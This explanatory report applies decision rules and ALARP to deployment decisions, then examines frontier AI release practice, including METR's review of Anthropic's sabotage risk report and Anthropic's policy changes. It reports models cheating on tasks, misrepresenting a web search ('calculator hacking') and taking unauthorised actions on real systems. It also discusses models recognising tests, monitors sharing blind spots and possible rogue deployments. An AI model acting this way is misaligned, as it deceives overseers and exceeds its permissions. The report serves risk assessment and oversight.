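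The result also depends on what counts as a loss. Waiting scores zero even though human drivers go on causing deaths. An assessor might instead count missed benefits as losses. If the system is sound, waiting then scores −100 and staged release scores −40. The worst outcome is now −100 for waiting and −80 for staged release, so maximin recommends staged release.

**Minimax regret** includes that comparison. The regret of a choice is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same situation. If the system is sound, waiting has a regret of 100 and staging the release has a regret of 40. If the system is flawed, staging has a regret of 80. The largest possible regret is 80 for staging, 100 for waiting and 1,000 for full release. Under minimax regret, the company chooses the option with the smallest of these, which is staging.

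A weakness of this rule is that adding an option the company rejects can change the rule's choice among the others. Suppose the company could also take the software apart in an expensive audit, which is worth −20 if the system is sound and 30 if it is flawed, because the audit finds the flaw. The largest regret rises to 110 for staging and is 120 for the audit, but stays at 100 for waiting, so the rule now selects waiting.

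**Expected value** weights each payoff by its probability. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, full release is worth 100 − 1,100*p* and staged release is worth 60 − 140*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 40/960, or about 4%. Above that, staged release is better until its value reaches zero at 60/140, or about 43%. If *p* is higher still, the company should wait.

Nobody knows *p*, but a rough idea is often enough. If assessors agree that the chance of a flaw is between 5% and 30%, staging has the highest expected value throughout that range. A range of 20% to 60% is harder, because staging is worth 32 at 20% and −24 at 60%. Someone who considers every value in the range equally likely can use the average, 40%, at which staging is worth 4 and narrowly beats waiting. A more cautious person judges each option by the least favourable probability in the range, and waits. They use the same evidence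 and differ only in how much they dislike not knowing the odds.

All these results for staging depend on a small release limiting the damage. Suppose the first failure is just as bad in a small release as in a large one, as it might be for a reactor. Staged release then loses 1,000 if the system is flawed. Its largest regret rises to 1,000, so waiting is now best under minimax regret as well as maximin. Staging then never has the highest expected value, since full release gains more from a sound system and loses no more from a flawed one. Full release has the highest expected value if the chance of a flaw is below about 9%, and waiting does otherwise.

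Weighing expected value can also lead to great caution. If the loss were 100,000 instead of 1,000, a release of either kind would be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw were below about one in a thousand. Few assessors could justify that much confidence in the argument for a new learned system, so most could conclude that it should wait without needing a special precautionary rule.

Waiting can be worth more than the table shows, because the table assumes the company does nothing in the meantime. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 10% and further work would settle whether the system has one. The company could then release a sound system fully and withhold a flawed one. If the delay loses none of the benefit, this plan is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, compared with 46 for staging now. It remains the better choice as long as the delay loses less than about half the benefit of a sound system. If the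 work would settle nothing, the company gives up the 46 and learns nothing. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether its supporters can say what evidence they are waiting for and how they expect to get it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law uses another rule, which does not require anyone to list all the outcomes. Employers have to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, the rule divides risk into three bands:

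- At the top, risk is intolerable, and only extraordinary circumstances can justify it.
- In the middle, it is tolerable if reducing it further is impracticable or would cost far more than the improvement is worth.
- At the bottom, it is broadly acceptable, and operators do not need to make a detailed case.

In the middle band, the test requires an operator to adopt a safety measure even if it costs a little more than its benefit. The operator may refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

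The campus shuttles' engineers might add a lower sensor to detect people lying on the path. Suppose it costs £200,000 for the whole fleet, and that preventing a death is worth £2 million. If the engineers expect the sensor to prevent 0.05 deaths over the life of the fleet, the benefit is £100,000. The cost is only twice that, so they should probably fit it. If they expect it to prevent 0.001 deaths, the benefit is £2,000 and the cost is a hundred times the benefit, so they can reasonably refuse. If they know only that the true figure is somewhere between the two, they can't use this calculation to decide.

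Software engineers are often in that position. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the comparison needs realistic estimates of an improvement's cost and the risk it removes, sometimes before anyone has designed it. British nuclear inspectors could not measure how much a given software technique reduced the risk from a plant, so they relied on accepted good practice and engineering judgement. Littlewood and colleagues also found that a safety case acceptable in one British industry might not be acceptable in another. They suspected this was partly because ALARP is hard to apply to software.

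Some improvements can be justified without calculation. For example, engineers should fit a cheap sensor if it removes an obvious danger. They may also have to pay for more evidence, such as longer testing, even when it doesn't make the system any safer. Rushby mentions a companion principle for this, "as confident as reasonably practicable".

Before any of this, someone has to decide which band the risk is in, which requires an upper bound on it. If the best available bound on a driverless car's death rate is well above the intolerable level, the car might be very safe, but it could also be in the top band. A strict regulator would then refuse to allow its release, however many sensors the engineers had added. A more lenient one would accept good practice instead of the bound, as inspectors did for conventional software, but engineers are still working out what good practice is for learned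 components.

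## Whether these rules carry over to frontier AI models

Engineers worked out these rules for machines with one job. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. The same model may answer a medical question, write a sales letter, and work for hours as an agent that runs commands on a company's computers. Someone still has to approve its release, usually without knowing how often it will fail badly.

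How far the rules help depends on the harm. Some harms happen often enough to be counted, such as a model claiming to have searched the web when it hasn't. Others are rare and could be catastrophic, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or sabotaging its developer's safety research. The table lists eight conditions that cars largely meet, with a judgment on whether AI models meet each one.

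| Condition | Frequent harms | Rare catastrophic harms |
|---|---|---|
| A countable unit of exposure | Holds for chat, partly for agents | Partly holds |
| Harms of limited size | Holds | Fails |
| Failures independent across copies | Partly holds | Fails |
| A human baseline | Partly holds | Partly for misuse, fails for loss of control |
| A defined area of use | Partly holds | Fails |
| Test behaviour that matches real behaviour | Holds if tests replay real conversations | Nobody has shown that it holds |
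| No adversary | Partly holds | Fails for misuse |
| The ability to withdraw the system | Holds if the developer hosts the model | Partly holds |

### Exposure and the size of the harm

Waymo took years to collect 271 million miles, but AI developers can count messages or conversations instead, which accumulate much faster. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that people query language models billions of times a day. A failure that happens once in a million queries would occur about a thousand times in a billion. The developer of a popular model could therefore measure how often the failure happens within days, if it can recognise the failure.

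Counting works less well when harm builds up slowly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over months of separate chats, ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Counting the bad messages would not measure the effect of the whole series. Agents raise a similar problem, because one task can involve hundreds of commands, and whether the last one is dangerous may depend on all the others.

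A car crash harms a few people, and the company can then stop the fleet. Most bad chatbot answers do less damage than a crash, but a model that helped a terrorist make a weapon could do far more. When the first failure can be a catastrophe, a small release doesn't limit the loss. Staged release lost its advantage in that case in the earlier payoff table.

### Copies that can fail together

Cars in a fleet share software, as copies of an AI model do, but an unusual hazard such as a hopping kangaroo confuses one car at a time. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may work on every copy, and people can share it online within hours.

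Developers also use copies of a model to check each other's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considers how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitors its coding agents. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, thought it plausible that a prompt that triggered misbehaviour in the agents would also affect the monitors.

If two monitors each miss 1% of sabotage attempts and their misses are independent, both will miss one attempt in 10,000. If one attempt in 1,000 involves a trigger that disables both monitors, they will both miss about 11 in 10,000. METR recommended using several different models for important reviews. That should help, though models trained on similar data may still share weaknesses.

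### Human baselines and areas of use

For everyday tasks, a developer can compare a model with the professionals who do the same work. For misuse, the natural baseline is the harm that people would do without AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method for estimating how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. Researchers break a typical attack into steps, estimate how it would go without AI, and then use test results to estimate the difference AI makes. Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cyber risk.

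Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, has no human equivalent and no relevant historical data. The closest comparison is an employee who secretly works against the company. Anthropic argued that some of its protections against such insiders would also work against Claude, because it would add further safeguards before giving the model higher security permissions than a single insider has. METR mostly agreed, but pointed out that the model can probably look for weaknesses in many more places than any one employee can.

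The campus shuttle has one route and a top speed. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise patients' notes can set similar limits. The model's developer can't set them for every customer, because what the model can do depends on the prompts people give it and the tools and systems they connect to it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not even list the ways people could misuse their systems.

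### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Language models have developed this ability without anyone programming it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their diesel cars to recognise an emissions test.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 records of the model at work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 99% to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In 62% to 76% of runs of tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

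If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves outside them. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a method that replays real conversations instead. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, removes the model's last reply from each, and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counts the misbehaviour in the new replies. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

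The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, and checked the method on earlier releases afterwards. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, in the categories where the team could compare the two. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

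These are good results for frequent harms, but for GPT-5.4 the method was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Changes in what people asked mattered much less, and alone would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. So last month's conversations approximate *p(x)*, the frequency of each situation, fairly well, whereas car engineers struggle to estimate it. The approximation would be less reliable after a big change in what the model can do.

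Agents are harder to simulate because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the team wants to predict. So the team had another model imitate the responses of files, programs and websites. When the team gave that model the original session, the matching code and records of past responses, a judge could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. With a billion messages a day, behaviour at that limit would still occur 5,000 times a day.

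### Rare answers and determined users

Researchers can study rarer failures by asking a model the same question thousands of times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small models whose parameters are public, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. With one standard answer per question, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 tries per question, Llama had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

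Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may well keep asking an AI model until it provides them, whereas pedestrians don't keep stepping in front of a car until it fails to brake. A model's average failure rate over ordinary users therefore understates what a determined user can get from it.

Brute-force repetition is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collected answers from that copy, and corrected for the alteration:

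estimated risk = average of *h* × (probability of the answer from the original ÷ probability from the altered copy),

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered copy answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers. The original's risk is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer at all, but 500 from the altered copy were enough to estimate risks of about this size.

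The method requires access to the model's parameters and a second AI model to judge harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. They also found that an estimate for one question may be a poor guide to the risk when the same question is worded differently. For one question put to Phi-4, the worst of 25 harmless rewordings raised the estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%.

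Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such bad cases before anyone meets them. For each test query they estimated the chance that it would produce a particular harmful output. They then fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries and extended it to a larger number. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level of risk that one query in *n* exceeds. Their formula is

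−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*α*),

with *C* and *α* estimated from the test.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the harmful output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10⁵ chance. The exponent has fallen by a sixth, from 6 to 5, and under the formula it falls by a sixth of its current value with each further factor of ten. It reaches about 3.5 at 100,000 queries, so the worst query in a deployment of that size should produce the harmful output about once in 3,000 tries.

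When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. About a third of all their forecasts of the worst query for such information were too low. Forecasts this accurate can help a developer decide which safeguard to fix first, but they don't bound the risk, because they may be too low and have no stated level of confidence.

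The forecast assumes that real queries come from the same mix as the test queries, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may change their approach in response to the model. They checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, and going from a thousand queries to a billion is a factor of a million. In the example above, the formula predicts that the worst query in a billion would succeed about once in 47 tries, but nobody has checked whether the pattern continues that far. Researchers also have to name the harmful output first, so the method can't find a problem they haven't thought of, like the kangaroo.

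### Taking a model back

Withdrawing a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers is easier than recalling a car, because the developer can switch every user back to an earlier version at once. If the developer has published the model's parameters, however, other people may have kept copies. Withdrawal also doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as putting a hidden weakness into a company's code.

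The developer must also know that the model is running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged it plausible that AI agents working inside these companies had both the ability and a reason to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. It did not report that this had happened.

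Exposure can begin with a company's internal use of a model, long before the public release that the person signing has to approve. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls for periodic outside assessments of how companies use AI internally.

### METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The report covered actions the model might take on its own that could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic judged the risk "very low but not negligible".

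METR reviewed the argument and agreed with it in March 2026. It had more access than TÜV SÜD seems to have had at Waymo. It read the unredacted report, asked more than two dozen questions and judged the claims one by one. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but had only one minor point reworded. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

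Anthropic's case had four main claims:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Agree |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's secret reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Agree, with significant issues in the reasoning |

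The uncertain claim matters most, because a clean test result is weak evidence if the model could have hidden its goals. METR expected that models could recognise the artificial test scenarios, and wanted Anthropic to study how this affected their behaviour. The tests had also missed some milder misbehaviour. On one set of long software tasks at METR, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five at first thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or was likely to be able to within three months, given better tools. All five changed their answers after follow-up questions, and METR worried that the questions had pressured them. METR rejected another Anthropic argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"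 section* (2026), partly because a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Given these gaps, some of METR's confidence came from the weeks of public use, which is a mileage argument like the ones for cars. If the period was four weeks and passed without a catastrophe, the 3/*p* rule supports a limit of three catastrophes per four weeks, or 39 a year. The number of conversations doesn't change this limit. Ten times as many would lower the limit per conversation tenfold, but there would also be ten times as many conversations in the next four weeks.

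An assessor who was already confident in the model before deployment can claim more, but weeks of use without a catastrophe add little to that confidence. If the assessor was 90% sure at the start that the model had no catastrophic flaw, the chance of a catastrophe in the remaining 48 weeks of the year could still be as high as 7.6% after four weeks without one. This figure comes from applying the worst-case reasoning that Bishop and colleagues use for fleets.

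Public use is better evidence about what the model can do. Many users try to get as much as possible out of a new model, so if Opus 4.6 had been far more capable than Anthropic's employees believed, some users would probably have noticed. That partly fills the gap the survey left. Users also give the model real tasks, so misbehaviour that it suppresses only in tests should start to appear.

The record is much weaker evidence that the model has no hidden goals. Sabotage can take a long time to cause harm. For example, a weakness that the model hid in a program in the first week might not cause harm for a year. Four weeks may therefore be too short, as the intervals between doses were in the TGN1412 trial. Several of the dangers in Anthropic's report also concern the company's own research, and public chats provide little evidence about that.

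A week also counts as clean if sabotage happened but nobody noticed it. METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, up from 10%. Outsiders usually can't check the record because, as OpenAI notes, user conversations are private.

Evaluation awareness affects this argument even though real use is not a test. A model that can recognise a test might also recognise when people are watching closely or when there is little to gain. If it waited for a better opportunity to misbehave, it would behave well for the first four weeks, as a safe model would, so those weeks would not help anyone tell the two apart.

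Anthropic tried to test whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that tests would miss it, but often enough that it would still happen in a large deployment. The model performed poorly, but Anthropic thought the test had not brought out its full ability and put no confidence in the result. There is no evidence that the model did misbehave in this way.

The evidence from weeks of use also came too late to justify the original release, and it may be weak evidence about the next model. In a pilot report on an earlier model, Anthropic (2025) left out most evidence from after release so that the same analysis could apply to similar later models. METR thought Opus 4.6 might differ enough from Opus 4.5 in scale and training that the older model's good behaviour would not offer strong assurance about the newer one.

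### The dispute over safety cases

Anthropic's report resembles a safety case, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about whether safety cases suit frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues, the most doubtful, argue that safety cases come from mature technologies with well-understood hazards and cannot rule out unknown risks. Developers still struggle to list the hazards of frontier AI, so relying on a safety case "may create a false sense of safety", especially about failures that are hard to predict and do great damage. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether safety cases could be appropriate under some conditions.

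In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) blame the way AI researchers have used the method. Habli also worked on the BIG argument at York. The three argue that much of the AI work uses the term "safety case" without following the practice. AI researchers typically start once a model exists and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and tests are only one step in the argument.

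Feakins and colleagues would start the safety case before training and continue it until the developer retires the model. A developer might have to justify its choice of training data or consider whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. They also want clearer arguments. In one published example, nothing explains why the test evidence supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

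Starting earlier would probably reveal some hazards while they are still easy to fix. But it would not provide the knowledge that makes design arguments convincing for engines. Nobody can yet calculate how a change in training affects a model's goals the way engineers can calculate how a thicker blade affects an engine's strength. Anthropic did argue from its training methods as well as its tests. METR broadly accepted that argument but saw some tension between it and the cheating.

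A third group is more concerned about the person who signs off on deployment. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a polished safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but may no longer be when they work under time pressure and AI drafts the documents. They propose that the decision-maker claim in writing that she understands enough to make this decision, and then support the claim.

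The decision-maker would have to show that she can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. She would have to show the same for the system, the decision and how others had framed the decision for her. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robot maker that wants to use an AI coding agent, and to the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They devised tests of understanding but have not given them to a decision-maker, so nobody knows whether the tests would identify someone who had only memorised the documents.

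The idea would still have been useful for Opus 4.6. METR complained that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would contradict its conclusion that the model had no dangerous goals. Someone who understood the argument should be able to specify this, and should have done so in writing before the tests began.

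## How frontier AI developers decide on release now

Tests of a new model's knowledge of dangerous biology often fail to settle whether the model is dangerous. A high score shows the model knows a lot, but not that it would help a real attacker build a weapon. In 2025 the leading developers assumed the danger was real and released such models with stronger safeguards. Anthropic replaced that rule in February 2026 with a wider judgement about risks and benefits, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models.

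### Release with stronger safeguards

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to protect it with a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was meant for models that might help people with fairly modest resources and expertise to make chemical or biological weapons. It includes classifiers (AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers), checks on customers who are exempt from those filters, and controls against theft of the model's parameters.

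Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them, though it had not confirmed this. Anthropic (2026) later called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them was only weak evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

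OpenAI took the same approach to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that a model would help novices make biological weapons.

This rule is cautious about the model, but it still leads to a release. The developer no longer has to show that the model is harmless, so the decision depends on a safety case arguing that the safeguards work. That case is hard to make when a user is determined. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and the attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Developers therefore also need to detect repeated attempts and respond quickly.

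The rule also blocks a model's release if nobody can build the safeguards it requires. Anthropic met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. At higher levels, it might have needed to protect its models from the world's most capable state hackers, and it cites a RAND report that calls such security "currently not possible". If it couldn't provide that protection, the old policy would have required it to stop.

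### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current one on 2 December. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
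|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new kinds of such weapons | Apply those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
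| Sabotage by the model itself | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that models won't make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Log and analyse all critical AI development, test the models' behaviour, and research better security | A strong argument covering users, thieves, company insiders and the models |

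A "strong argument" of this kind is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the last column unilaterally. It commits more firmly to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must estimate the residual risk from each danger (the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations") and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy sets no numerical limit, so Anthropic judges each time whether the risk is acceptable.

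Anthropic's reports cover every public model, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic can release a model before the next report, but it publishes a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed. It must publish an analysis of a significantly riskier internal model within 30 days of recognising the risk.

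**Competitors.** Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. This is like positive risk balance, but the comparison is with other AI models instead of human drivers. How well the argument works depends on the harm. Suppose five companies offer models that would help a terrorist equally well, and the terrorist needs only one. Withdrawing one model wouldn't reduce the danger, although withdrawing all five would remove it. But if each model has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is about 4.9%. Withdrawing one model reduces it to about 3.9%, so a company can't use the other four models to excuse the risk from its own.

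Anthropic also argues more broadly that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument could justify accepting the extra 1%, but only if the company's influence on other developers reduces the total risk by more than that.

Some of Anthropic's promises also depend on its competitors. It will delay development and release if it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse. These promises are the closest the policy comes to the view that release should wait. Anthropic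 admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

**Approval.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report and any resulting release plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

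Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review. The trust must approve the reviewers, who see almost the whole report. But they receive it up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so their review may arrive after the decision.

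### Arguments for and against the change

The best argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to recognise danger. If the company declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to pay for expensive safeguards or stop. The new policy weakens that incentive because the company can admit that a risk is high and still continue. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but became more positive for reasons like this, as they explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. They would rather Anthropic openly drop its promise to pause than keep it and fall behind, or keep it and use an exception that the old policy already contained.

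Their main worry is that Anthropic is more likely to release a model it considers too dangerous, because a finding of unacceptable risk no longer commits it to stopping. They also point out that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other developers might weaken their promises without adopting anything like the Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) adds that people had made important decisions relying on the promises Anthropic broke.

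The timing of the changes supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold of being able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to show how it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but as a precaution it published the sabotage report that METR later reviewed. Two weeks after the February statement, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

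Anthropic similarly raised its threshold for new kinds of weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people who might build them. Since May, it has covered only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic found in August that its models might give potential builders significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

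Fixing a threshold in advance is meant to stop a company from choosing a convenient one when a release is due. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold, for instance if it measured the wrong thing. But if the company can change the threshold as its models approach it, the public still has to trust the company's judgement.

### How Anthropic rates the risk

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the dangers of sabotage and known kinds of weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and new kinds of weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It concluded that the company's work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because continuing it enabled Anthropic to do useful things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI.

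That test is hard to fail because most of the benefits it includes come from Anthropic remaining a leading developer, and Anthropic itself judges whether it passes. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating for automated research, but it also considered evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* assessed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Staff asked how likely the model was to attempt something harmful, and how likely the attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. They considered Mythos Preview their best-behaved model so far, but rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was much more capable than Opus 4.6, and people were letting it do more work on its own. The large jump in ability also made the good behaviour of earlier models weaker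 evidence of how this one would behave.

In August, Anthropic set out its argument more formally. Misalignment, as it uses the word, is processing inside the model that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles, and that could affect what the model does. For each kind of misalignment,

expected harm = chance that it is present × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

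Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August supports the estimate with eight claims, which include these:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about it | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

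The formula would give a number if anyone could supply numbers for its inputs, but Anthropic rates the risk in words. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so the final rating is partly a matter of feeling. He would lean towards "medium".

The estimates also depend on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that its models probably can't hide what they are doing well enough to defeat its checks. If that is wrong, misalignment is more likely to have gone unnoticed, and the safeguards are less likely to catch it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous kind of misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and safeguards have a 1% chance of failing to stop it, but that each figure rises to 50% if the model can hide its behaviour. For an assessor who is 95% sure that it can't, the chance of both is about 1.3%, instead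 of 0.01%.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in August because of incidents in tests of its models' hacking ability. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as the tests required, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online.

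The company thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Its view of the arguments seems too generous. As thezvi points out, one of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", so the total can hardly be "very low".

He also argues that the incidents weaken the claim that Anthropic would notice a problem. Its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during the tests, and nobody noticed until events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. The monitoring of ordinary internal work can also miss problems. An AI monitor flags suspicious actions, a second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the real problems.

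Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 spend 24 minutes checking a draft of the misalignment assessment against internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, Claude called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version. Claude also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them. This kind of review is quick and evidently useful, but Claude may share the weaknesses of the models it is assessing. The trust did not use its power to request an outside review.

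The August report also corrected February's rating for known kinds of weapons from "very low" to "low". Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have revealed dangerous exchanges.

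Staff had a Claude model search the exchanges afterwards, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. By the 3/*p* rule, finding none in 30 shows only that fewer than about one in ten of the 378 were concerning. The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations the model failed to flag.

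The February report did not cover these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

### Limited access and internal models

Anthropic released Mythos Preview first to its own staff and then to a small group of customers. Because so few outsiders had access, Anthropic excluded the dangers of outside use from its April assessment.

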